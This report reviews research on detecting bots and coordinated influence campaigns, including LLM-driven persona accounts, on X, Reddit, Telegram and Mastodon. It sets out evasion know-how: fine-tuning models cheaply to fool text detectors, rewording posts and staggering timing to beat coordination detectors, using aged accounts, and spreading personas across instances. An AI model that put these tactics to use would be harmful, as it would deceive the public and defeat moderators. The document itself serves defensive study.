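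Pacheco and colleagues also checked the bot scores of accounts in three of the datasets. Coordinated accounts were more likely than others to have high scores, but in two of the datasets most of them had low scores, as human accounts do. Some of those accounts probably belonged to people, so the low scores weren't all detector errors. Still, a search for bots alone would miss much of a coordinated campaign.

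To measure precision, the researchers checked by hand whether the accounts in the suspicious groups were coordinated. Precision was high for the White Helmets reposts, whatever the minimum activity for including an account. It was low for the cryptocurrency data, largely because many of the groups were promoting something else. The researchers did not measure recall because nobody knew how many coordinated accounts the data contained.

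Measuring recall requires operations whose members are already known. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) examined seven kinds of action, including hashtags, links, replies and reposts, in 26 labelled datasets of information operations. Its method agreed with the labels better than previously reported methods did, although the tests were not exactly equivalent. Labels in this field often come from platform takedowns, so they leave out the campaigns that platforms missed.

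### Activists, fans and breaking news

The largest group in the midterm data was, in a sense, a false alarm. Its 404 accounts had posted through "Backfire Trump", an app that sent a tweet to the president whenever someone died from gun violence. The posts were automated and coordinated, but the app published them for users who presumably supported the cause. Pacheco and colleagues also warn about share buttons on news websites, through which thousands of unconnected readers post an identical message.

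Giving rare traces more weight doesn't solve this problem. If 50 fans of a little-known band repost everything it announces, those posts are rare in the sample as a whole, so the fans look very similar to one another and the procedure would group them as readily as it would group 50 bots.

News can also make people act at the same time. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected posts from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers and forward one another's posts. On 13 June 2025, the first day of that month's war between Iran and Israel, the channels published 10,201 messages about the region's conflicts, ten times the usual number. One forward in ten normally came within about two minutes of the original post. A rule that treated any two channels as coordinated if they forwarded a post within minutes would therefore flag many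 ordinary channels.

One response is to use a shorter time window. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a study of the White Helmets campaign that linked accounts only if they had reposted a tweet within ten seconds of its publication. An operator can evade that rule by slightly delaying reposts.

Iannucci and colleagues instead compare the timing of each pair of accounts with what chance would produce. They repeatedly shuffle the times of each account's actions and count how often the shuffled actions fall as close together as the real ones. The result depends on how they shuffle. One version draws new times from each account's own daily habits, so two people who are both active in the evening don't look suspicious, but fans who all respond quickly to an announcement still do. Another version draws from the times at which all accounts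 acted on the same item. This version doesn't flag the fans, but it could also miss a botnet large enough to have caused most of the burst of activity.

Comparing every pair of accounts creates further false alarms. A sample of 10,000 accounts has about 50 million pairs. If the method kept every tie that had a one-in-a-thousand probability of arising by chance, it would keep about 50,000 ties between independent accounts. Each account would have about ten of these ties on average, enough to join nearly all the accounts into a single group.

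In three of their five cases, Pacheco and colleagues kept only a fixed share of the strongest ties between accounts, which limits the size of the groups. But this method keeps some ties even when the sample contains no campaign. Iannucci and colleagues found that their search methods returned unusually tight groups for nearly every kind of action, including cases where the groups were not the known operation. So a tight group alone is weak evidence that anyone organised it.

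*Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) re-examined claims that different states' operations on Twitter had worked together, using five traces: reposts, very fast reposts, links, hashtags and similar text. Iannucci and colleagues report that the statistical evidence for cooperation between states disappeared once they included ordinary accounts as controls.

Even real coordination is not always deceptive. For example, a union might openly ask its members to post at noon. Murero (2026) argues in *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* that investigators also need evidence that the participants misrepresented who they were or how they were organised.

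### Adding up machine-text scores

Another approach looks for coordination through signs of machine writing. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, had GPT write messages, placed them in streams of real posts and compared several machine-text detectors. The best one used RoBERTa, the language model that BotRGCN also uses to process tweets. Grimme then combined the detector's results by user, period and topic, and found clear patterns from the artificial campaigns.

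Adding up a detector's verdicts on many messages can reveal machine writing even when a single flag is weak evidence. Suppose a detector flags 70 percent of machine-written messages and 10 percent of human ones. If people wrote all 1,100 messages on a topic in one day, the detector would flag about 110, give or take 10. If a model wrote 100 of them, the detector would flag about 170, far outside the normal range. But if a model wrote only ten, the detector would flag about 116, which could easily be chance.

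Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023) had already found the same limit in *Lost in Transformation*. Unreliable classifiers could still reveal a campaign, but only if it spread a large amount of artificial content at the same time.

The example also assumes that the detector's errors are independent. This is least likely when the scores being combined come from one person's posts, because someone who writes formally may trigger the detector repeatedly. When Yang and Menczer averaged scores by account, the resulting cut-off still flagged roughly a third of the humans.

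Grimme also applied the method to real posts from the 2024 US presidential election and found growing amounts of AI-generated content, along with coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics. Nobody knows which of these posts a model wrote, so the growth is in what the detector flagged, and it could partly reflect a change in subjects or in how people write. Many people also use a chatbot to polish their own posts, and a popular topic could attract hundreds of them without an operator coordinating them. Investigators can use these findings to decide which topics and accounts to examine, but not to count LLM-driven persona accounts.

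### Can AI swarms hide their coordination?

Schroeder and colleagues describe a harder case, in which malicious AI swarms pursue a shared objective while varying their tone and content and adapting to how people respond. One operator could run thousands of personas that mostly follow local conversations and only occasionally synchronise with a central program. This variety could remove much of the similarity that coordination detection measures.

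The main reply is that every campaign needs a common purpose. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* examined "astroturfing" campaigns, which pose as grassroots movements, on several continents and found remarkably similar patterns in all of them. It argues that these patterns are hard to hide because every information campaign has to coordinate its messages. It adds that people who run fake accounts, unlike real supporters, have little motivation to make each persona distinctive.

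Language models weaken the argument about motivation, since a program can write a hundred distinct characters almost as easily as one. The need for common messages remains, but how much it reveals depends on what the operator wants. Some hypothetical goals:

| Goal | What the personas have to share | Value to a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Send readers to one obscure website | Its address | High, because few other accounts link to it |
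| Promote a new cryptocurrency | Its name | High at first, lower if the coin becomes popular |
| Support a presidential candidate | The candidate's name | Almost none, because millions of others mention it |
| Make people distrust elections | An attitude | None, unless the method can compare opinions |

The fox8 accounts fit the first row because they linked to the same three websites. The Zurich accounts on Reddit were closer to the last row. They shared the goal of changing people's minds, but they argued about different subjects and almost never appeared in the same discussion.

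Pacheco and colleagues expected operators to paraphrase their messages with a language model such as GPT-2. They thought the paraphrases would keep the same hashtags because the campaign's targets would be the same, so they compared sequences of hashtags in the midterm data. A current model can just as easily drop the hashtags or choose different ones for each persona.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis addressed the dispute more directly by adding campaigns written by language models to their real Telegram data, so they knew exactly which channels took part. The campaigns ranged from copied text to paraphrases and translations, and varied in timing and size. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or synchronised posts failed once a campaign reworded its messages, left out the links or staggered the posts.

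A detector that compared the meanings of messages did better. It used a language model to turn each message into a vector, so two messages with the same meaning had similar vectors even if one was in English and the other in Russian. It detected "loud" campaigns, including those that used more than one language, but not quiet ones. It also produced more false alarms for some political perspectives than for others. People who hold the same opinion often say similar things, so the detector may flag a political community along with the campaign that imitates it.

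These results partly support both sides. Detectors that relied on surface similarity failed when posts varied, as the swarm argument predicts, but the common message still exposed campaigns that repeated it often enough. However, the researchers planted channels that broadcast to subscribers, and persona accounts that spend most of their time in conversation would repeat a message less often.

The researchers also built an artificial version of the whole Telegram network, in which language models wrote every channel's posts. Every detector failed on it. The simulated background posts were about 40 times more uniform in meaning than the real ones, so the similarity between a campaign's posts no longer stood out. Testing a detector entirely in simulation can therefore be badly misleading about how it would perform among people.

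Agents may also coordinate visibly if nobody tells them to avoid it. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that autonomous LLM agents can coordinate in patterns similar to those of real campaigns without direct human control. An operator who knew about detection could tell them to avoid such patterns. Fully autonomous campaigns are mostly a forecast for now, since Murero's review of the research found much stronger evidence for campaigns that people run with AI assistance.

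The disagreement is narrower than it may appear. Filippo Menczer helped write both the 2020 paper on coordination detection and the paper on swarms, which still recommends continuous monitoring for statistically unlikely coordination as the first line of defence. The monitoring is meant to make campaigns more expensive and riskier to run, because the researchers expect operators to train swarms that imitate real grassroots movements.

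### Small groups and lone personas

Iannucci and colleagues worked out how similar the members of a group must be before any method can find them reliably. They start with a p-value for each pair of accounts, the probability that two independent accounts would act at least as closely together as these two did. They then define the signal strength, μ, as the average of −ln *p* among the coordinating pairs, minus 1, which is its average for independent accounts. For a small group of *k* accounts in a sample of *n*, no test is reliable unless μ is above roughly

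√(2 ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1))

The next table applies this to a sample of 10,000 accounts. The last column gives the signal as a typical p-value (the geometric mean), which would be 0.37 for independent accounts. The formula is an approximation for large samples, so the values for the smallest groups are rough.

| Accounts in the group | Pairs in the group | Signal needed | Typical p-value needed |
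|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.31 | 0.27 or lower |
| 10 | 45 | 1.24 | 0.11 or lower |
| 5 | 10 | 1.95 | 0.05 or lower |

A group of a hundred accounts can be detectable even if each pair is only slightly more synchronised than chance, because the group has thousands of pairs and the small differences add up. Five accounts have only ten pairs, so each pair has to be much more synchronised. Even an ideal search that tried every possible group would need this much synchronisation, and methods that finish in a reasonable time may need a stronger signal or a larger group.

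If an analysis combines *M* equally strong, independent kinds of trace, the signal needed in each falls by a factor of √*M*, so four kinds halve it. Real traces are seldom equally strong. If an operator makes sure its accounts never post the same links, including links in the analysis only adds noise. Pacheco and colleagues combined reposts and links in the White Helmets data and got separate groups, which suggested that different campaigns had used different methods.

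A persona that acts alone forms no pairs, so this method cannot detect it, however much data is available on other accounts. The same is true of a hundred personas run by one operator if each has its own cause, audience and schedule, unless their shared software leaves some other common trace.

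## Tests of which signals survive an operator who adapts

A detector judging a persona that acts alone can use only the account's own text, history, behaviour and ties. An operator can try to fake all of these, but some are much harder to fake than others. A language model can reword a post in seconds, but an operator who wants a ten-year-old account has to wait ten years or buy one.

### What a single post can reveal

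Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on how well any detector can judge a text, which depends on the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human writing. TV is the largest difference between the share of machine posts and the share of human posts that fit any one description. If 30 percent of a model's posts contain an emoji and 20 percent of people's do, TV is at least 0.1. It is 0 if the model writes exactly as people do, and 1 if the two never produce the same post.

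A detector amounts to such a description, since it flags some posts and not others. Its recall therefore can't exceed its false-positive rate by more than TV. Applying this at every cut-off gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine posts is 0.1, the best possible AUC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, not much better than chance. With a TV of 0.5, it is 0.875. Catching 90 percent of machine posts while flagging 1 percent of human ones would require a TV of at least 0.89.

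The proof by Sadasivan and colleagues doesn't show how close real models come to human writing. They assumed that more advanced models come closer, but their evidence came from toy data and four sizes of GPT-2.

An experiment with tweets suggests that larger models aren't necessarily harder to detect. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) had four models write posts on eleven divisive topics, such as abortion and Brexit, and compared them with tweets from before March 2022. They trained a separate classifier on examples from each model. The classifier for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, was 99.0 percent accurate, and the one for GPT-4o was 99.9 percent accurate. GPT-4o's tweets were longer than people's and had far more emojis.

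Dawkins and colleagues also fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on up to 2,000 ordinary tweets. The classifier's accuracy on posts from the fine-tuned GPT-4o fell to 71.6 percent, even though the classifier had trained on that model's output. GPTZero, which had no such training, fell from 94.5 to 49.4 percent, and human readers fell from 61 to 54 percent. Fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 per model.

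A real operator would keep the fine-tuned model private. Classifiers trained on ordinary GPT-4o output were no better than chance on the fine-tuned version, and most of those trained on other fine-tuned models scored between 60 and 69 percent. Dawkins and colleagues conclude that detection isn't feasible without the exact model. That is fair for single posts, but the fine-tuned tweets still differed measurably from human ones, since 71.6 percent accuracy on a balanced test implies a total variation distance of at least 0.43 between them.

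Short posts are hard to judge even when nobody has fine-tuned the model. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, cut news articles, encyclopedia entries and product reviews to fixed lengths and tested three machine-text detectors that need no training. They measured length in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A full 280-character post has roughly 65. Their best detector, Binoculars, gave these results:

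| Length in tokens | Recall, with a cut-off set for each length | False-positive rate, with the cut-off for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 29% |
| 50 | 22% | 17% |
| 100 | 29% | 19% |
| 200 | 59% | 7% |

The separate cut-offs kept the false-positive rate near 5 percent at every length. At that rate, if one post in a hundred were machine-written, only about 4 percent of the 50-token posts that Binoculars flagged would be machine-written. The last column gives results for a detector tuned on longer texts and then used on posts. Scores for short texts vary more because they average over fewer words, so more human posts score above the cut-off. Janga and Zhan estimate that another of their detectors would need about 1,100 tokens to reach 80 percent recall.

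Other detectors fail on short text in different ways. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), cutting documents to 50 words lowered Fast-DetectGPT's recall from 72 to 32 percent, while its false positive rate stayed at 1 percent. RADAR's recall rose from 24 to 74 percent, but it also flagged 61 percent of the human texts. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the human texts that the detector wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for those it passed.

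Fitting the cut-off to the length of the text helps a trained detector considerably. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of Kazakh, reports false positives on 27 percent of 50-word texts at a cut-off of 0.5. A cut-off fitted to that length lowered the rate to 1.5 percent, with a recall of 79 percent. With length-specific cut-offs, the detector's recall was only 46 and 61 percent for two language models it had not been trained on.

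### What many posts can reveal

A platform seldom has to judge an account on one post. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, made this their reply to Sadasivan and colleagues, with a Twitter account as the example. If an account's posts are independent of one another, the distance between *n* machine posts and *n* human posts grows with *n*:

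TVₙ = 1 − exp(−*n* · *I* + o(*n*))

Here *I*, called the Chernoff information, measures how much a single post reveals, and o(*n*) is a correction that matters less as *n* grows. Putting TVₙ in place of TV in the earlier formula gives the limit for *n* posts. It approaches 1 unless the two kinds of writing are identical. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that the number of posts needed for an AUC of *A* grows in proportion to

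(1 / TV²) · ln(1 / (1 − *A*))

so halving the TV of a single post quadruples the number of posts needed.

Suppose a model ends 55 percent of its posts with a question, people do so in 45 percent of theirs, and nothing else differs. The TV of one post is 0.1, so the limit on the AUC is 0.595. In 200 posts the model will ask about 110 closing questions and a person about 90, give or take seven. TVₙ is then about 0.84, which raises the limit to 0.99. A detector that only counted closing questions would do roughly this well:

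| Posts | AUC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1% |
| 50 | 0.84 | 18% |
| 200 | 0.98 | 70% |
| 500 | Over 0.99 | 98% |

This makes an account with 200 posts far easier to judge than a single post, but the example assumes that all people ask closing questions at the same rate. Suppose instead that individual rates vary around the 45 percent average, with a standard deviation of ten points. Many people then ask more closing questions than the model does. With 200 posts, the AUC from counting questions is only about 0.82, and more posts could not raise it above about 0.84, because they only give a more exact measure of each person's habits. To do better, the detector would need features on which people differ less from one another than from the model. Variation between people is probably one reason why the text classifier that Yang and Menczer tried on Twitter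 still performed poorly when its scores were averaged by account.

Chakraborty and colleagues extended their proof to posts that depend on one another, in which case detection requires more posts. Their experiment with pairs of texts is less convincing. When a simple classifier was given two passages instead of one, its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores followed a bell curve, a second independent passage should have raised it only to about 0.81. Something else probably contributed to the increase, such as the same passage appearing in both training and test pairs.

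*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) provides better evidence, drawn from Reddit comments, product reviews and blogs. It reports tests of machine text that various methods had altered to look human. Text from the most successful method, which imitated individual writers, evaded all the detectors when they judged one document at a time. When the detectors averaged their scores over enough documents, they could again tell human and machine text apart. The number needed ranged from a handful to dozens, depending on the method and the kind of text. The researchers recommend judging an account on many samples, which platforms can do because they keep users' post histories.

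Correctly identifying an account's posts as machine-written doesn't prove that software runs the account, because a person writing in a second language may put every post through a chatbot.

### Katyal's test of account history

Katyal asked how well bots could still be detected if language models made text useless as evidence. A classifier using 24 profile and history features had an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for one using 12 text features. Using both kinds of feature raised the AUC only to 0.981.

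Katyal then trained the classifiers on 70 percent of the accounts and altered the text of the bots in the rest. In one test, Katyal edited the bots' tweets to match human tweets in their use of links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters, and in a harsher test replaced the text features themselves with values drawn from human accounts.

| Features | AUC, original text | AUC, edited tweets | AUC, replaced features |
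|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.842 | 0.785 | 0.466 |
| History | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Both | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.978 |

With 314 bots and 416 humans in the test, 0.466 is within the normal sampling error of 0.5, although Katyal describes it as well below chance. One would expect a result of about 0.5 once the bots have human values for every text feature.

The history row could not change, because both tests altered only the text. They show that a detector relying on history would lose little if text stopped working, but not that history is hard to fake. To test that, researchers would have to give the bots older accounts, more followers or a different posting rate and rerun the classifier.

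The text classifier was also weak. It used each account's biography and a single tweet, and relied on simple counts such as the number of words and links. A detector with 200 posts per account might do much better. But Katyal didn't use a language model to rewrite the tweets. A language model would also change the vocabulary and phrasing, so the edited-tweets test may understate how much rewriting hurts detection.

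Some of the history features take almost no effort to fake. Thirteen of the 24 describe the account's names or how complete its profile is, and an operator can set nearly all of these in minutes. The number of accounts followed, which an operator can change at will, had the second most influence in the combined classifier, after account age.

The data date from 2017 and 2018. Nearly half of the human accounts had a verified badge, which has been weaker evidence of who owns an account since X began selling verification in late 2022. Removing the six profile features, including the badge, lowered the AUC by only about 0.001. But the human accounts were also unusually popular, with a geometric mean of nearly 10,000 followers, compared with about 175 for the bots. Follower counts would probably separate personas from ordinary people much less well.

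### Aged accounts

Most of the fox8 accounts were older than the average human account in Katyal's data, so a classifier trained on that data would probably have counted their age as evidence of a human owner.

An operator who buys old accounts may find that many don't work. IntelEye's co-founder said that only a tenth of the accounts the firm bought worked. At that rate, each usable account costs ten times the price paid per account.

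A bought account may also come with its former owner's posts. Katyal suggests looking for a sudden change, such as six years of quiet hobby posts followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages, but didn't test the idea. Real users' posting can also change suddenly when they return to an old account or become absorbed in an election, and nobody knows how many of them such a detector would flag.

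Operators can avoid the change of owner by starting accounts now and using them later. People used to have to write years of harmless posts to do this. A language model can now write them cheaply, so the operator mainly has to wait.

### Behaviour and network ties

An operator who plans ahead can copy human activity with little effort. When *TRACE-Bot* used only the order of an account's actions, it did little better than chance on the BotSim-24 bots, which imitated human activity.

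An account's ties to other accounts are harder to fake because they depend partly on other people. But even the detector BotMoE did much worse when Liu and colleagues gave bots extra ties to humans and copied profile details.

### Language models as detectors and as a threat

In *What Does the Bot Say?* (2024), Feng, Wan and colleagues used language models to detect bots and to disguise them. For detection, they described an account's details, posts and ties in words and asked a model whether the account was a bot. They repeated this with five selections of the information and took a majority vote.

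Prompting a model with a few examples worked poorly, but fine-tuning ChatGPT on 1,000 labelled accounts worked well. The fine-tuned model reached 89.9 percent accuracy on TwiBot-20 and 76.9 percent on TwiBot-22. Its F1 was 2.6 percent higher than the best older detector's on TwiBot-20 and 9.1 percent higher on TwiBot-22, although some older detectors had trained on about 8,000 labelled accounts for the first dataset and 700,000 for the second. Its false-positive rates were still high. Judging by the published scores, it flagged about one human in five on TwiBot-20 and one in three on TwiBot-22.

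Feng and colleagues had language models reword posts by the bots in TwiBot-20, change which accounts those bots followed, or do both. The table gives each detector's lowest accuracy under any of these changes.

| Detector | Original accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BotRGCN | 73.7% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuned ChatGPT, majority vote | 89.9% | 85.0% |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 29.6 percent, is the fall in BotRGCN's F1 from 0.766 to 0.539 when only the ties changed. But this copy of BotRGCN was weak from the start, since other researchers had measured BotRGCN's accuracy on the same benchmark at 85.7 percent. A better-trained copy might have lost less.

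ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 2.3 percent on average. Some of that stability may come from account details such as age and follower count, which Feng and colleagues left unaltered because language models can't easily change them. Like Katyal's test, theirs therefore can't show how well the detector would work against an operator who bought old accounts that already had followers. The test also used conventional bots from 2020 with altered posts and ties, not accounts that a language model had run from the beginning.

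### Signals by cost to fake

The table lists the signals roughly from cheapest to most expensive to fake. The order is partly a judgement, because of these researchers, only Dawkins and colleagues estimated a price.

| Signal | Cost to fake | What the tests found | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, biography and accounts followed | Minutes of work | Changing whom bots followed cut BotRGCN's F1 from 0.77 to 0.54 | Moderate: old bots and a weak copy of the detector |
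| Wording of a single post | $26 or less to fine-tune a model | A trained classifier fell from 99.9 to 71.6 percent accuracy | Strong: several studies agree that short posts reveal little |
| Order and timing of actions | Some planning | Accuracy was 55 percent on bots that copied human activity | Moderate: one simulation |
| Account age | The price of an old account, or years of waiting | Age separated the bots of 2017 and 2018 from humans, but most fox8 accounts were older than the average human's | Moderate: nobody has tested a detector on deliberately aged accounts |
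| Wording across many posts | A convincing human style in every post | Detectors recovered once they had enough documents | Moderate: theory and experiments, but no real persona accounts |
| Similarity between accounts | Limits on what the accounts can promote together | Detectors found loud campaigns but missed quiet ones | Moderate: mostly planted campaigns |
| Followers and replies from real people | Winning strangers' attention | Detectors did worse when bots had more human ties | Weak: nobody has measured how easily LLM-driven personas win them |

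## What can be detected on Mastodon

What a detector can do on Mastodon depends on who runs it, because nobody holds every account's history, connections and login records the way one company does on X or Reddit. Each instance stores its own members' accounts, plus whatever posts and connections reach it from other instances.

### Who can see what

The administrator of an account's home instance sees the most. According to Mastodon's documentation, new members must confirm an e-mail address, and the software limits how quickly accounts can sign up from one IP address. If the instance approves new members by hand, the administrator can also ask applicants why they want to join. The November 2026 beta of version 5.0 shows moderators which app an account registered with, according to Releasebot's *Mastodon Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the project's own notes.

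Other instances get none of these details. An instance subscribes to a remote account's posts when one of its own members follows that account, so it may hold only part of the account's history. Conversations can be incomplete too. Before version 4.5, people often couldn't see replies posted on other instances (Mastodon, 2025). Version 4.5 checks for missing replies when a user opens a page, and again every 15 minutes.

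Outside researchers can collect posts through each instance's public interface. For *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025), Zia, Castro and colleagues gathered 219,577 posts this way, dated March to June 2023, by 44,840 accounts from 50 instances. Researchers have no official list of instances to sample from. *Understanding the growth of the Fediverse through the lens of Mastodon* (2021) describes the website instances.social as the usual substitute. The same paper also notes that users can move their profile to another instance, which could split an account's history in two.

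| Information | Home instance | Other instances | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail and IP addresses | Yes | No | No |
| Reason for joining | If the instance asks for one | No | No |
| Public posts and their times | All | Those that reach the instance | Those that instances make available |
| Follows | All of its members' ties | Mostly ties to its own members | Lists that users leave public |
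| Bot label | If the owner ticked the box | Same | Same |

An operator can also set up an instance and create all the personas there. Only the operator can then see the sign-up details, so other administrators have to judge the accounts by their public behaviour.

### What this means for each kind of detector

Mastodon doesn't come with a bot classifier. The spam-fighting measures in its documentation are confirmation e-mails, sign-up limits, blocks on e-mail servers and IP addresses, and automatic alerts that administrators can connect to other programs. Mastodon's *Sovereign Tech Agency funding* (2026) describes plans for an optional service, due by mid-2027, that scans posts for spam and illegal material. It would probably not flag a persona account that posts neither.

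An administrator could calculate many of the features that account and behaviour detectors use, such as account age, posting rate and the gaps between posts. But the detectors' training data comes mostly from Twitter. Mastodon has no central verified badge, far fewer users and a default limit of 500 characters per post, so values that were typical of bots on Twitter may be normal on Mastodon.

No published test appears to have trained a detector on X accounts and evaluated it on Mastodon, so nobody knows how much accuracy would drop. When Hays and colleagues tested detectors on a Twitter dataset they hadn't been trained on, the detectors often did little better than chance, and moving to another network is a bigger change. *Navigating Decentralized Online Social Networks* (2025), an overview of the field, describes bot detection tools for decentralised networks as at an early stage.

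Mastodon probably hinders graph-based detectors the most, because many of them need the ties of an account's neighbours as well as its own. The average instance has only about 77 active accounts, so many of its members' ties lead to accounts on other servers. The instance has a list of whom its members follow, but not a full list of whom those remote accounts follow. Accounts probably also have fewer ties than on X because there are fewer people to follow.

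Administrators have an advantage over academics in detecting coordination. If 20 new accounts share an IP address or an unusual e-mail server, the administrator can see it even if their posts have nothing in common. But this works only within one instance. If an operator puts one persona on each of a hundred instances, each administrator has a record of only one, and nobody can see that all hundred signed up from the same place. A researcher could still compare the accounts' public posts, but with the same limits as on other platforms.

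Machine-text detectors transfer most easily to Mastodon because they need only the text. Mastodon's 500-character limit is nearly twice X's old limit, but Janga and Zhan's results for short texts suggest that the extra length helps only slightly. Many posts are also much shorter than the limit.

### Tests on Mastodon posts

Zia and colleagues made one of the few measurements of bot detection on Mastodon. They trained a separate classifier for each of the 50 instances they studied, using a multilingual language model and 128 labelled posts per instance, a number they thought a volunteer could manage to label. Each classifier judged one post at a time by its text.

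They then tested a form of federated learning, in which instances improve one another's classifiers without sharing their labelled posts. In their system, FedMod, each instance:

1. trains its classifier on a small batch of its own posts
2. picks two other instances whose trending hashtags are most like its own
3. fetches the numerical weights of their classifiers and averages them with its own
4. repeats the process, by default once a day.

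Without sharing weights, the classifiers had an average macro-F1 of 0.69 for detecting bot posts. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for bot posts and one for all other posts. Sharing weights raised the average macro-F1 to 0.73, or to 0.70 if each instance's partners were chosen at random.

These scores are modest. Bots wrote 19.4 percent of the posts, so a program that never flagged anything would have a macro-F1 of about 0.45. A score of 0.73 could result, for example, from catching 55 percent of bot posts while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the others.

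The labels are a bigger problem for anyone looking for hidden personas, because a post was labelled as a bot's only if the account's owner had ticked the bot box. A persona that hides its automation would be labelled human, so the classifier would learn to classify it as human. The researchers also split the data into training and test sets by post rather than by account, so a weather bot could have had posts in both, and the classifier might have recognised that bot's template.

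An outside researcher may also get little history for each account. In their data, the 3,371 labelled bots averaged 13 posts each and the other accounts about four, which is too few for most measures of timing or repetition.

Sharing classifiers also has a risk, because an operator who runs an instance could join in and send misleading weights. Zia and colleagues tested a similar problem with their classifier for harmful posts. When half the instances labelled posts the opposite way from the rest, the shared classifiers did worse than those that instances trained alone.

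*FedACK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a second federated system, classifies whole accounts using profile details and the text of their posts. Each participant keeps its accounts private and sends classifier weights to a central server. A shared generator produces artificial examples that reflect all participants' data, so each participant can learn about kinds of bot it hasn't encountered. Another component converts text in different languages into a common numerical form.

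FedACK was up to 15.19 percent more accurate than other federated methods when the participants' data differed greatly. But the study simulated those participants by dividing two Twitter datasets unevenly to imitate separate platforms, so it tested the method on uneven samples of Twitter and not across networks. On Mastodon, the method would also need a central server that instances trusted. Each instance would need its own labelled bots and humans, and one with 77 active accounts may never have confirmed a bot.

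One small study, *Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024), has tested existing moderation. In mid-2024, the researchers posted AI-generated content from an automated account on each of eight platforms, including the Mastodon instance mastodon.social. None of the platforms stopped the accounts, although Mastodon's rules required bots to identify themselves. For ethical reasons, the researchers avoided contact with other users, so people on Mastodon had little reason to notice the account and report it to moderators, who depend heavily on reports.

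### Spam attacks and AI-written applications

The documented attacks on Mastodon mostly involve spam, and moderators often found useful evidence in sign-up records. In a May 2023 spam wave, attackers used hundreds of domains and thousands of Microsoft e-mail addresses, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2023). Sunny Garden's *Spam Comes To The Fediverse* (2023) adds that the attackers registered from hundreds of IP addresses and moved to other instances as mastodon.social got better at blocking them.

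Blocking addresses one by one is a poor defence against an attacker who has so many. Server logs were more useful because they showed that many of the accounts had registered with the same OAuth credentials, which identify the app requesting access. Other instances and outside researchers could not have seen these shared credentials.

A later attack targeted small and abandoned instances that let anyone register. TechRadar's *Mastodon is being hit with an increasing number of spam attacks* reports that Eugen Rochko, then Mastodon's chief executive, urged administrators to approve new members manually and block disposable e-mail addresses. According to Mastodon's changelog, an instance with open registration now switches to manual approval if no moderator has been active for a week.

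Manual approval works best when spammers don't take the trouble to write a convincing application, and language models have made writing one easy. Moderators of the Hachyderm instance reported in *A Minute from the Moderators* (2025) that more and more spam accounts were using automation to generate plausible reasons for joining. They suspected AI-written text in many cases and had enough text to confirm it in some.

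Kyle Kingsbury, who helps run a small instance, described a similar attack in *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess* (July 2025). For almost six years, a short question on the sign-up form had kept out nearly all spammers. Then the instance began to receive convincing applications from accounts that later posted links to market research reports. The accounts all used the name "mrfr", linked to the same domain and had Indian IP addresses. Administrators of different instances compared notes informally and realised that the attack was coordinated.

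Mastodon 4.5, released four months later, lets administrators block usernames by partial match, according to AlternativeTo's *Mastodon 4.5 launches with quote posts, enhanced moderation, and reply fetching* (2025). Such a block would have stopped these accounts, but the attacker could have avoided it by varying the names.

These accounts were easy to identify once they had joined, because they posted obvious spam and did not try to build a persona. Kingsbury expects that moderators would find it nearly impossible to recognise an attacker who first had a model write ordinary posts. As with fox8, the known cases come from careless operators.

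### Could detectors have caught the Notre Dame bots?

The private Mastodon server at Notre Dame, where students missed most of the bots, is a more controlled case because the researchers knew which accounts were bots. Profile features would have been useless for detection, since the researchers had created every account, human and bot, and each had a numbered name and a blank profile.

Activity looks more promising. The bots averaged 28.5 replies each per round, compared with about 13 for the humans.

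In the best case, each group's reply totals would have varied only by chance around its average (a Poisson distribution). Flagging every account with at least 20 replies would then have caught about 96 percent of the bots and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the humans. Real people vary much more than that, so the false-positive rate would probably have been higher.

The number of replies per bot may also have varied widely. Each round had eight discussions, and only a fraction of the bots kept replying after the opening period. If most bots had replied once per discussion while a few replied constantly, most would have had eight replies, fewer than the average human, and a cut-off of 20 would have missed them.

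Even a good result would be weak evidence about other bots, because the researchers set the schedules. They chose how many bots would continue and for how long, and told the humans when to reply. A real operator could bring the bots down to the human average by changing one setting.

The other detectors would have faced these conditions:

| Detector | Could it have run? | Likely value |
|---|---|---|
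| Botometer | Only with most of its inputs missing or identical | Very low |
| Digital DNA | Yes, but every recorded action is a reply | No better than counting replies |
| Timing of posts | Yes | Unknown, since the design set windows for both groups |
| Graph-based detector | On replies, with about 42 accounts per round | Low, with too few accounts for training |
| Coordination detection | Yes | Low, since the design put everyone in the same discussions |
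| Machine-text detector | Yes, on each account's combined replies | Probably the highest |

Digital DNA fails here because it encodes a history of replies as a string of Cs. A bot with 29 replies and a person with 13 therefore share a stretch of 13 letters. The length of the shared stretch depends only on how often the less active account replied.

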